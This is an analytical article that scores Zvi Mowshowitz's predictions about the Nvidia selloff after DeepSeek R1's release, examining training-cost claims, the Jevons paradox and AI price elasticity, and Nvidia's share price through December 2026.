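# Zvi Mowshowitz's predictions about the DeepSeek R1 Nvidia selloff of January 2025, scored

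## The selloff of 27 January 2025 and what Mowshowitz predicted

Shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, fell 17% on Monday 27 January 2025. The fall erased $589 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss by any company in US stock market history, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. The previous record was also Nvidia's, a loss of about $279 billion in September 2024. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that had released a strong model and seemed to have trained it for very little money. Many of them reasoned that Nvidia would sell fewer chips if good AI needed so few.

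Zvi Mowshowitz writes the newsletter "Don't Worry About the Vase", and Marcus's *Has the Chinese government figured out the fact that GPUs ≠ AGI?* calls him an "AI analyst". He thought investors were wrong, and argued in three long posts that week that cheaper models would raise demand for compute, the processing power that AI needs. He also disclosed that he had bought more Nvidia stock as the price fell. The posts are mostly running commentary on other people's reactions, and the predictions scattered through them include few numbers.

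### The order of events

Liang Wenfeng, co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in 2023, and High-Flyer owns and funds it, according to a Wikipedia entry quoted by the blog mjtsai (2025) in *DeepSeek*. In late December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose language model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, and published both models for anyone to download and run.

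Mowshowitz reviewed R1 before the selloff. In *On DeepSeek's r1*, he placed its output "a notch below" that of o1, the OpenAI model that had introduced this way of working. R1 cost about $2.19 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $60 for o1.

US exchanges were closed for a holiday on the day R1 came out, so investors had four full sessions that week to respond. DeepSeek's publicity grew over the following weekend. Its phone app, out since 10 January, overtook ChatGPT on Monday 27 January to become the top free app in Apple's US store, as Reuters reported in Geo News' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). Mowshowitz opened the first post by saying that the market had not reacted to V3 or R1, then panicked over an app. He took this as a sign that share prices were following attention rather than information. The inference is reasonable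 but not conclusive, since the app's popularity was itself news about DeepSeek's reach, and Mowshowitz granted that someone could interpret the events that way.

### The $5.5 million figure

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives $5.5 million as the cost of V3's training run, but many people that week took it to be the cost of creating R1. DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the hours its chips spent on the run by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market after US export controls barred it from selling its better chips there.

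| Stage | H800 hours | Value at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training into a usable assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| V3 total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| From V3 to R1 (DeepSeek disclosed this in September 2025) | 147,000 | $294,000 |

So the figure is the rental value of the chip time in one successful run. DeepSeek wrote in the same report, a month before the selloff, that the figure leaves out earlier research and trial experiments. In *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday*, the second of the three posts, Mowshowitz listed further omissions. DeepSeek had assembled its own cluster instead of renting chips, and had tuned the hardware to the software, which cost far more than $5.5 million. The figure also excludes the engineers, the gathering of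 data and the step from V3 to R1. The first post included an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that a year of DeepSeek's operations cost closer to $500 million, and perhaps over $1 billion.

The step from V3 to R1 turned out to be the smallest of these omitted costs. Mowshowitz guessed in the third post that it had cost "a few million more". The later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) puts it at $294,000, using the same rental-based calculation, which again leaves out failed attempts and salaries.

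There was nothing irregular in DeepSeek's way of counting. The team behind *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model, cites the V3 figure as a typical example of how developers report training costs, though it chose to report elapsed time instead as more representative of what the work takes. Mowshowitz had himself accepted the number a month earlier. In *DeepSeek v3: The Six Million Dollar Model*, from 31 December 2024, he called it fair "if you exclude non-compute costs, which is standard", and thought the $2 rent if anything too high. (The title of that post can't have helped.)

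The Wikipedia entry of 28 January compared DeepSeek's cost of $6 million with $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much as comparable models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American lab Anthropic, is a closer comparison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that week that the model had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. On that basis DeepSeek's saving was several-fold, which is large but smaller than in the other two comparisons.

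Some people doubted that even the training run cost only $5.5 million. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed on television that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, the more powerful chips that US rules kept from China. US officials later told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of them, while Nvidia said that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News. Mowshowitz thought that the run probably did cost $5.5 million on H800s, that the full cost was orders of magnitude higher, and that the achievement was impressive either way.

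He concluded that much of the panic came from misunderstanding this number. If investors believed that $5.5 million was enough to build a frontier model from scratch, they would also believe that American companies had ordered far too many chips. Lawfare likewise described the figure as a marginal cost. In testimony to Congress, Allen rejected the argument that DeepSeek's efficiency means developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips.

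The correction helps the case for Nvidia less than it may seem to. Salaries and data collection are real costs, but that money doesn't go to Nvidia, so leaving them out has no bearing on chip sales. The cluster and the research compute do matter, but even with them included, DeepSeek had shown that a good model could be made with much less chip time than most people had supposed. Whether that is bad for Nvidia depends on what everyone else does with the same techniques, which is the subject of Mowshowitz's predictions.

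### The predictions and how to test them

Mowshowitz wrote the first post, *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*, while the market was open on Monday, and put Nvidia's fall at 11%. AFP reported in Fortune's *DeepSeek spells crisis for American AI companies* (2025) that the fall had passed 15% by early afternoon. Nvidia ended the day down about 17%. Mowshowitz said that he was writing fast and expected to refine his views on the market. The second post followed on Wednesday 29 January, and the third, *DeepSeek: Don't Panic*, later that week. None of the posts gives a probability for a market claim, a target price or a date by which Nvidia should recover. The tests below are therefore reconstructions, and some could be stricter.

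**Spending on compute.** Mowshowitz wrote in a heading that capital spending on compute (money put into long-lived assets such as chips and data centres) would continue to go up. Under it he endorsed a point by the forecaster Peter Wildeford about American companies. He also wrote that he did not think America would cut back or cancel data centres and power plants it would otherwise have built, and that the reaction would be, "if anything", to build more. In the second post he asked whether companies should abandon their plans for giant data centres and answered "Of course not."

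This is the firmest of the predictions and the easiest to check, because the largest owners of data centres (Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, often called hyperscalers) report their spending every quarter. Cuts, pauses or cancelled projects in 2025 and 2026 would count against it. Higher spending would be only weak evidence for it, since these companies already planned to spend more before R1 was released. Upward revisions to those plans after 27 January would be better evidence.

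**Demand for Nvidia's chips.** Mowshowitz believed that better and cheaper open models would "on net drive demand up rather than down". "On net" implies that some buyers would need fewer chips. His reason was the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently raises total use of it. He expected much of the growth to come from inference, the running of finished models to answer users.

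Mowshowitz also said he would be wrong if AI were close to the limit of its abilities, so that more compute brought little improvement, and people had only a fixed set of uses for it. Efficiency would then make the same work cheaper. A reader had raised another possibility, that models would become small enough to run on laptops. Mowshowitz replied that R1 was nowhere near that point, and that people would want powerful hardware for the best results anyway.

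**Nvidia selling everything it makes.** In the same sentence Mowshowitz added that Nvidia could have sold its whole output with or without DeepSeek because of how it sets its prices. He meant that Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay, so they queue. Long waits and sold-out production would support this claim, while unsold stock, price cuts or cancelled orders would count against it.

The addition makes the claim about rising demand harder to test. If Nvidia sells its whole output whether or not DeepSeek exists, record sales would occur either way and are not evidence that cheaper models raised demand. The evidence has to come from measures that can change while output is fixed, such as the length of the order book, the hourly rent cloud companies charge for a chip, or Nvidia's decisions to have more chips made. Rents are the most useful because they respond within weeks. If rents held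 steady or rose after R1 while the supply of chips grew, that would support Mowshowitz's claim. A drop would be harder to interpret, because older chips lose value every year anyway.

It also weakens the case for buying the stock, because a company that cannot make more chips and does not raise its prices earns nothing extra from higher demand, at least until it expands production.

Mowshowitz thought the fall was fundamentally about "the vibes". In his view, people had bought Nvidia partly for its earnings and growth, and partly because the price had been rising and they feared missing out. DeepSeek weakened the second motive. Investors who had borrowed to buy the stock then had to sell as it dropped, which pushed it down further. As evidence that mood played a part, he pointed to Bitcoin, which had fallen 5.4% over 24 hours although DeepSeek had no bearing on cryptocurrency.

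By Wednesday, in the second post, Mowshowitz was sympathetically describing the view that this was a wrong-way move, meaning the price moved in the opposite direction to what the news justified. That is a stronger claim than overreaction, because it implies that Nvidia should have risen on Monday. He argued that Nvidia would surely have fallen on news that AI progress was hitting a wall, so it made little sense for it to fall on news of progress too. But in the same post he wrote that mood and narrative were not "the whole Nvidia drop".

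A quick recovery without fresh news would fit forced selling, as would steady profit forecasts from analysts. Lower forecasts or reduced orders in the following months would point to fundamentals as the cause. A recovery that took many months would be weak evidence either way, since much other news would have affected the price by then.

Mowshowitz ends the first post's discussion of the market by saying that he would stay invested and that he "bought more Nvidia today". He also repeated that none of this was investment advice. The purchase implies a forecast that the shares would do well from that day's price, but he didn't say what he paid, how much he bought or how long he meant to hold. Someone who bought with the stock down 11% would have lost about 6.6% by the close. The fair test is Nvidia's return from that Monday's prices compared with the wider market, over more than one period.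 Whether the shares returned to their close of Friday 24 January is a separate test of whether the fall as a whole was a mistake.

Even a large profit on Nvidia stock would not prove Mowshowitz's diagnosis. He already owned the stock and had long thought it undervalued because investors underrated what advanced AI would do, a view that could prove profitable even if he had misjudged DeepSeek entirely. Others held similar views. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly invoked the Jevons paradox, and on the Monday evening Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, suggested that DeepSeek might not be as dangerous to Nvidia as many assumed.

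Replying to an argument that DeepSeek was improving faster than its rivals, Mowshowitz wrote that he fully expected "a v4 and r2 some time in 2025". He expected them to far surpass V3 and R1, and "probably" every other model then available. He also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to far surpass the then-current generation of models by the end of the year.

The first half is correct only if DeepSeek released models under those names by 31 December 2025. A more generous reading would accept a much better successor under any name. *DeepSeek-R1* provides baselines for "much better". On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, R1 solved 49.2%, and the best American model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 50.8%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and OpenAI's o1 scored 75.7%. Gains of a few points would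 not count as "much better". This prediction also matters for the others, because if models had stopped improving in 2025, that would have been evidence for the ceiling that Mowshowitz said would invalidate his view of demand.

### What Mowshowitz conceded

The posts are less one-sided than their titles. In the first, Mowshowitz thought the news was rather terrible for OpenAI, whose shares the public could not buy, and potentially bad for Meta, which had meant to lead in open models. He thought stiffer Chinese competition would hurt various American companies and wrote that "some decline in various places is appropriate". He did not say how large the decline should be or whether it should include Nvidia.

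In the third post he discussed a long, pessimistic analysis of Nvidia by Jeffrey Emanuel, which the financial columnist Matt Levine thought might have set off the selling. Emanuel argued that Nvidia's advantages over its competitors were weak and concluded that the industry had bought far too much compute. Mowshowitz strongly rejected that conclusion, but found it "not implausible" that investors overrated Nvidia's advantages and that R1's design pointed to tougher competition ahead. This concession matters for the scoring because, if buyers moved to other suppliers' chips, spending on compute could soar as Mowshowitz predicted and Nvidia could still prove a poor investment.

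He also accepted one fall as justified. When Nvidia dropped about 5% on reports that the Trump administration might restrict sales of the H20, another chip the company made for China, Mowshowitz wrote that he would "give the market a real decline here". Lost Chinese sales reduce Nvidia's revenue directly, regardless of the argument about efficiency.

Mowshowitz also made a prediction about export policy in the first post, almost in passing. He did not expect Washington to be foolish enough to scrap the controls, and thought Trump would certainly not let China buy American chips just because DeepSeek had impressed people. Trump later decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, which Marcus describes as unpopular with both parties. The decision loosened the controls without abolishing them, and Trump may have had reasons other than the one Mowshowitz ruled out, so the prediction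 failed only in part. The decision also makes the effect of DeepSeek on demand harder to test, because Nvidia's revenue also reflects any sales it gains or loses in China when the rules change.

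## The argument that cheaper AI raises demand for chips

Mowshowitz's forecast for chip demand rests on an argument the economist William Stanley Jevons made in 1865, that better steam engines would not reduce coal use. As *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, summarises the reasoning, efficient engines made coal power cheaper, so people used it more widely. Total coal use could then rise even though each engine burned less for the same work. This effect, called the Jevons paradox, doesn't always occur. For example, few people buy a second fridge because fridges have become cheaper to run.

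Whether it occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the compute needed for a unit of AI work, such as answering a question, falls by a factor k, and competition pushes the price down by the same factor. If the elasticity is e, people buy k^e times as much AI work. Each unit takes 1/k as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of k^(e−1). For a tenfold gain in efficiency:

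| Elasticity | AI work bought | Total compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | falls by 68% |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people use three times as much AI and still need about two-thirds less compute. The paradox therefore requires use to grow faster than efficiency, which happens only if the elasticity is above one. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, derive the same condition for total spending.

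The formula assumes that sellers pass on the whole saving. If they cut the price only fivefold after a tenfold gain in efficiency, an elasticity of 1.2 raises use 6.9 times, and total compute falls by 31%. If a seller instead cuts prices by accepting a lower profit margin, each answer takes as much compute as before, so any extra use needs extra chips.

### Mowshowitz's version, and Amodei's

Mowshowitz reasoned from what chip buyers would want. He wrote that if he were running Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, he would want as many GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells) as he could get, "even more than before". He never gave a figure for the elasticity.

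Part of this demand would come from research, since a lab with more compute can run more experiments and might reach the next advance first. The rest would come from inference. Even a lab that needed no more chips for training would need them to serve users, and Mowshowitz expected people to find an enormous number of uses for very cheap models. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer because they generate intermediate steps. He thought people would buy a great many Nvidia chips for inference even if R1 were the only model they had for ten years.

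He also expected DeepSeek's methods to give better results with more compute. He suggested that Meta should ask what it would get by training the same way with $5.5 billion of compute instead of $5.5 million. In the third post he discussed a team at UC Berkeley that had built a reasoning model on top of existing ones for $450. A lab that cared about quality would have good reason to spend $4.5 million or $450 million on the same step. Mowshowitz also quoted a comment that DeepSeek's chief executive had called chip controls the company's biggest obstacle, which suggests that DeepSeek still needed chips.

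The research argument is persuasive, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Mowshowitz drew. Labs compete with each other, so each cares about how much compute it has relative to its rivals. If they all become ten times more efficient, none of them has a reason to give up chips, but it isn't obvious that they should want more. Cheaper inference could increase demand for chips, but only if the price elasticity of demand for inference is above one.

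Mowshowitz made an exception for the case where AI is close to the limit of how useful it can become. He associated that view with people who don't believe in AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can. The exception seems too narrow. Even without such a limit, elasticity could stay below one for years because companies take a long time to find uses for AI and reorganise their work around it.

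Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued separately that labs spend more on training as it becomes more efficient, because they put the savings into better models. He estimated that better methods were making training about four times more efficient each year, and said V3 roughly fit that trend. He predicted that American labs would adopt whatever was new in DeepSeek's methods and continue towards training runs costing billions of dollars.

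Mowshowitz thought this made sense if each tenfold increase in spending buys a fixed improvement, but that condition isn't quite sufficient. Suppose a lab spends C on compute, its methods have efficiency A, and every fixed improvement is worth the same amount of money. The model's value is then v × ln(AC), where v is constant, and value minus cost is greatest at C = v, whatever A is. So when efficiency improves, the lab gets a better model but spends the same amount. Spending rises only if later improvements are worth more than earlier ones. That is plausible if a model that can work unaided for a week is worth far more than one that can work for an hour, but it is a prediction about AI's future, and investors who doubted it had no reason to accept Amodei's conclusion.

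### Others who made the same case

Satya Nadella of Microsoft invoked the Jevons paradox and predicted that AI use would "skyrocket" as AI became more efficient. Taken literally, this is a weaker claim than Mowshowitz's, because use can grow quickly while total compute falls. Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery, the economics blogger Noah Smith and Jeremy Kahn of Fortune also argued that week that cheaper AI need not hurt demand for chips. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thought Nvidia's stock had moved in the wrong direction.

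Some of these people had reasons to favor this conclusion. Microsoft sells AI computing, and Amodei was calling for tighter export controls, which matter only if chips matter. Mowshowitz was more cautious than some of the people he quoted. When the AI commentator Roon wrote that more efficient training makes concentrated compute matter "even more", Mowshowitz disagreed and said only that compute would still matter a lot.

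He therefore deserves little credit for originality. If the argument was right, it is evidence that people who followed AI closely understood the news better than the investors who sold on Monday. It is much weaker evidence that Mowshowitz forecasts better than the others who made the same argument, though he did buy shares because of it.

### The case against Nvidia

In an essay published just before the selloff, Jeffrey Emanuel gave several reasons why Nvidia's advantages might not last. Large customers were designing their own chips, start-ups such as Cerebras and Groq offered different hardware, and new software was making it easier to run AI on chips other than Nvidia's. He separately concluded that the industry had overbuilt.

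Nvidia's revenue from AI chips depends on how much compute the world buys, what share of it comes from Nvidia, and the price per unit. If total compute doubled while Nvidia's share fell by a third and its prices fell by a quarter, its revenue would not change. The Jevons paradox concerns only total compute, so it does not rebut the prediction that Nvidia will lose customers to its competitors.

That expectation had some basis. Demirer and colleagues list Cerebras and Groq among the companies that run open models for paying customers, and note that Anthropic trains and runs its models on Amazon's chips as part of the two companies' partnership. By publishing R1, DeepSeek gave Nvidia's competitors a strong model to offer.

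Mowshowitz had conceded that competition was a risk, but he was much more dismissive of the claim about overbuilding. He mocked the idea of betting against Oklo, a company developing small nuclear reactors, on the theory that AI companies would want less power after discovering that AI worked better than expected. He admitted that he hadn't researched whether Oklo's share price was reasonable. But overbuilding is partly a question of timing. Chips lose value within a few years, so even if demand eventually grows more than enough to use them, it may come too late for the owner of a data centre.

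People might also run small models on laptops and phones instead of using chips in data centres. Mowshowitz had pointed out that R1 was too large for that, but he was collecting designs for a home machine that could run it, the cheapest of which would cost about $6,000. R1 needs a lot of memory, but it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so it needs relatively little processing and suits cheaper hardware.

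Local models are most likely to take over the easy tasks. Demirer and colleagues scored the models that developers were choosing in late 2025 on an intelligence index. Models chosen for translation averaged 0.32, and those chosen for programming averaged 0.51. Programming is also among the heaviest uses of AI, so data centres could lose translation and similar work and still keep most of their demand.

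### How AI use has responded to price

Most of the published estimates use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one interface. The data cover prices and use in detail but leave out apps such as ChatGPT and most companies' direct contracts with AI labs.

The lowest estimate comes from *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Across models, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. If total demand responded that weakly, a tenfold gain in efficiency would cut compute by about 88%.

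The result doesn't support that reading, because the plot compares different models and the expensive ones tend to be better. Their quality attracts customers and hides the effect of price. The study doesn't try to establish causation, and it reports "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek's V3. Anthropic found weak price sensitivity among its business customers, whose most common tasks tend to cost more than the rarer ones. That finding has the same problem, because businesses will pay more for the tasks that are worth most to them.

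Demirer and colleagues controlled for quality by comparing prices for the same model, which often differ because any company can host an open model. Across 32,539 daily observations, the elasticity was 0.55 before they accounted for differences between models and 1.08 afterwards. Their strictest comparison was between hosts of the same model on the same day, allowing for lasting differences between hosts, and it gave an elasticity of 1.11. The standard error is 0.22, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.7 to 1.5.

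Even 1.11 overstates how much total use responds to price. A developer who moves to a cheaper host increases that host's sales without using any more AI, and OpenRouter's software automatically sends many requests to cheaper hosts. The researchers therefore interpreted their results as evidence against the Jevons paradox in the short run. They did not rule it out in the long run, because firms need time to decide how much to use AI.

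*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis at New York University, analysed weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026. Lisk grouped models by developer and tier into 20 products and fitted a standard economic model of how buyers choose between them. The average elasticity for a product was 0.78, or 1.10 under a different assumption about the size of the market outside OpenRouter. Buyers mostly switched between open models or between proprietary ones, and rarely between the two groups.

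Lisk's equation also implies an elasticity of about 0.1 when the price of every product falls at once. That is the price coefficient, 0.211, multiplied by one half, the share of the market outside OpenRouter. The figure is very rough, because the outside share is only assumed and the method removes any growth that all products share in a given week. Still, it suggests that most of the 0.78 comes from switching between products.

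Evidence for an elasticity above one over longer periods is mostly theoretical. In a simulation in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), halving the price of AI more than doubles token use, because cheaper compute encourages people to give models more complex work. The mechanism is believable, but a simulation can't show how strongly real buyers respond.

Product launches give some indication of whether new models bring new use. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, followed usage on OpenRouter from January to April 2025, the months just after the selloff. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly took users from its predecessor. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not among the strongest models, grew quickly with no visible loss to its competitors. This is close to what Mowshowitz had predicted for cheap models. However, OpenRouter's traffic rose from around 50 billion to over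 250 billion tokens a day over the same months, so much of Gemini's growth may have had other causes. Fradkin called the response to price an open question.

Use also grew without price cuts. In Lisk's data, weekly tokens tripled in six months while the prices of individual models barely moved. The price of a model as capable as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years, according to Demirer and colleagues, yet the average price developers paid per token stayed roughly constant during 2025. Developers kept moving to better models instead of keeping the savings. This resembles Amodei's account of training, except that here customers reinvest the savings. The evidence supports the prediction that demand would rise, but better models seem to have contributed at least as much as cheaper ones.

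In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discounted the mid-range and cheap versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, but left the strongest version, Sol, at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8 times for Luna, 5.6 times for Terra and 1.1 times for Sol. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that Luna's list price fell by roughly 80%. If OpenRouter's customers paid that price, the price elasticity of demand for Luna was about 1.6. But most of OpenAI's gain in market share came from other labs, so total use across all labs must have responded much less.

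Figures from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending for American businesses, are less encouraging for the Jevons argument. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the effective price per million tokens fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68. Use has to grow by 69% to offset that fall. Volume was growing, but Ramp warned that it might not grow enough.

Some of the fall came from customers choosing cheaper models, the reverse of what developers on OpenRouter had done in 2025. The strongest models' share of tokens dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month, as some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, also reports that the top 1% of spenders cut their AI spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

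Lower spending on tokens doesn't necessarily mean less demand for chips. OpenAI attributed its price cuts to greater efficiency, which would reduce the compute needed for each token, but it was also under pressure from cheaper Chinese models. To the extent that it cut prices by accepting a lower margin, its customers could spend less while using just as much compute.

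## What Nvidia's share price shows

Nvidia shares bought at the close on 27 January 2025 were up 57% by the end of that year and had doubled by October 2026. Two months later they were up only 17%, a smaller gain than the S&P 500's. How well Mowshowitz's trade did therefore depends on the end date, and much of the price movement in between had little to do with DeepSeek.

### The price since January 2025

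Nvidia last split its shares in June 2024, so the closing prices below are directly comparable.

| Date | Event | Close | Change from 27 January close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January 2025 | Last close before the fall | $142.62 | |
| 27 January 2025 | The selloff | $118.42 | |
| 28 January 2025 | Rebound | $128.99 | +9% |
| 4 April 2025 | Lowest close of the year | $94.31 | −20% |
| Second week of June 2025 | First close above the pre-fall level | just over $142.62 | +20% |
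| 10 July 2025 | First close above $4 trillion in market value | $164.10 | +39% |
| 29 October 2025 | First close above $5 trillion | $207.04 | +75% |
| 31 December 2025 | End of year | $186.50 | +57% |
| 6 October 2026 | Record close | $239.24 | +102% |
| 4 December 2026 | Latest close | about $138.75 | +17% |

Mowshowitz wrote that Nvidia rose 8.8% on Tuesday 28 January and had got half its losses back. The rise started from a smaller base, so the recovery was slightly smaller, at about 43% of the loss, and the stock was still 9.6% below Friday's close (0.831 × 1.088 = 0.904). On 3 February, after Trump ordered tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, Nvidia closed at $116.66, below its close on the day of the selloff.

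Anyone who bought Nvidia at the 27 January close was furthest behind on 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. They were down 20%, while the S&P 500 had lost 16%. When Trump paused most of the tariffs on 9 April, Nvidia rose 19% in a day, a bigger move than the DeepSeek fall.

Limits on sales to China then held the price back. On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia disclosed this on 15 April, along with an expected charge of about $5.5 billion, and the shares fell 6.9% the next day. Investors evidently agreed with Mowshowitz, who had accepted in January that limits on the H20 would justify a real decline. In July Nvidia said that the government had promised to grant licences.

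By the end of 2025 the purchase looked excellent. Nvidia had risen 57% since the selloff, compared with 14% for the S&P 500. A Bloomberg anniversary story in Insurance Journal put Nvidia's gain at 58% and quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling the reaction to DeepSeek a "massive overreaction".

Over calendar 2025, the PHLX index of chip companies rose about 42% and Nvidia rose 39%. Measured from the end of the 27 January selloff, Nvidia gained more than the index, because it had fallen 17% that day and the index only 9%. Someone who bought Nvidia in the dip therefore did better than other chip investors because Nvidia recovered its larger loss. Someone who shared Mowshowitz's view of compute but bought memory and storage makers, such as Micron or Seagate, would have done even better, since those shares were among the S&P 500's biggest gainers that year.

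Most of the gain then disappeared in two months. The record close was on 6 October 2026, according to Dow Jones' *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025* (2026). In November, Nvidia's board investigated the chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his personal conduct and possible risks to national security. Phillips (2026), in *Nvidia Shares Just Crashed Nearly 30% in Five Weeks*, attributed much of the fall early that month to fears that Nvidia would lose Huang and that Washington would close China to its chips. By 11 November, the stock had had a larger five-day fall than in the DeepSeek crash, according to Ehsan (2026), in *Nvidia Just Had Its Worst 5 Days Since 2022*.

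Nvidia's share price fell another 7.8% on 4 December on news that the company would delay its quarterly filing. MarketWatch's *Nvidia's stock falls further as 10-Q filing is delayed* (2026) reports that the company confirmed weaknesses in its financial controls. Dow Jones' *Nvidia Shares Extend Losses as Accounts, Huang Future in Focus* (2026) attributes the total loss since October, around $2.4 trillion, to the scrutiny of Huang and a broader selloff in AI shares.

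The S&P 500 closed that day at 7,297, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026). Excluding dividends, it had risen 21% since its close on 27 January 2025, while Nvidia had risen 17%. Nvidia was still about 3% below its close on the Friday before the selloff.

Mowshowitz's own result is unknown. If he had bought when he wrote his first post, with the stock down 11%, he would have paid about $127 a share. His largest loss at any market close would have been 26%, and by 4 December 2026 he would have had a gain of about 9%. *Nvidia-Aktie nach +20%* (2026) gives a low of $124.50 in November 2026, which would have briefly put him at a slight loss.

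The trade beat the market by a wide margin over one year but lost to it over almost two. The one-year result deserves somewhat more weight, since scandal and accounting problems at Nvidia are unrelated to whether investors misread DeepSeek. But good luck should be discounted too. The rise to $239 also reflected nearly two years of news that nobody had in January 2025, and part of it was the usual return on a volatile stock in a rising market.

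### What caused the fall

If something other than DeepSeek caused the selloff, Mowshowitz's diagnosis was wrong even where the trade made money. In Understanding AI's *I don't believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia's stock*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that something else did cause it. DeepSeek had trained its models on Nvidia chips, so Lee didn't see why its success should hurt Nvidia, and R1 had been out for a week before the price moved. He thought it more plausible that someone had tipped off traders about tariffs on chips made in Taiwan, which Trump announced later that Monday. Shares of Nvidia and its Taiwanese chip manufacturer, TSMC, did not fall again after the announcement, which Lee took as a sign that the market had already priced in the tariffs. He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this.

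The week's delay is less strange than it looks. A timeline by Sherwood News has Nature covering DeepSeek on 23 January and the Wall Street Journal on 25 January, a Saturday. The Journal set DeepSeek's $5.6 million beside Amodei's estimate, from the year before, of $100 million to $1 billion for building a model. Monday was the first chance to trade after that comparison reached a large financial readership. (It was also a poor comparison, for the reasons already given, but that only helps to explain the size of the reaction.)

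How other shares moved is better evidence of the cause. Broadcom, which helps large technology companies design their own AI chips, dropped 17%, as much as Nvidia. TSMC lost about 13%, AMD only 6%, and Apple rose 3%. TSMC makes chips for both AMD and Apple, so a leak about Taiwanese tariffs should have hurt them badly. Insurance Journal notes that the American power companies Vistra and Constellation also sold off. Fear that AI would need fewer data centres is an obvious reason to sell their shares, while tariffs on Taiwanese chips are not.

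Fortune reported that the PHLX chip index had its biggest one-day drop since 2020, and quoted a market strategist who had never seen such a gap between panic in chip shares and a moderate fall in other technology shares. This gap also fits a scare about demand for compute.

Mowshowitz considered the tariff theory in his second post and mostly rejected it. He argued that investors already partly knew about the threat, that Trump might be bluffing, and that such news did not justify a 17% fall. The last point is weaker than it seemed at the time, because Nvidia rose 19% on tariff news in April. But the whole market jumped that day, while the S&P 500 lost only 1.5% on 27 January.

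His best argument was that if insiders had sold ahead of bad news, Nvidia's shares should not have rebounded by almost 9% after that news was made public. Lee took the absence of a second fall as support, but it is just as easy to explain if traders didn't believe Trump.

By June 2025 Mowshowitz had softened his position, and in *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment* he called it "possible" that much of the reaction was really insider trading on Trump's policy announcements. He gave no new evidence for this, and it fits poorly with the rest of the post, which says that investors lacked "situational awareness" and misunderstood the Jevons paradox. To the extent that sellers were acting on inside knowledge of tariffs, they were not misreading DeepSeek. He took the episode as proof that the efficient market hypothesis is false. That hypothesis holds that share prices reflect available information,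 and insider trading moves private information into prices, so it would be a strange counterexample.

Fear of tighter export controls is a more moderate explanation for the drop. Roon listed it as plausible, since an impressive Chinese model might provoke the US government into blocking more of Nvidia's sales. Monday's price probably reflected some of this fear, but it can't have reflected all of it, because Nvidia fell again on Wednesday when reports of possible H20 limits appeared.

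Jeffrey Emanuel's essay probably also contributed. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse* summarises a MarketWatch story that credited the essay with helping to start the selloff. But DeepSeek's efficiency was one of Emanuel's arguments against Nvidia, so the essay was more one of the ways the news reached investors than a separate cause.

Emanuel also told MarketWatch that a company that will earn outsized profits for only a couple of years should not trade at 30 times its earnings. At that multiple, three years of unchanged profits cover a tenth of the price, and the rest depends on later years. Investors could therefore have expected Nvidia to sell every chip it made in 2025 and still had reason to sell the stock.

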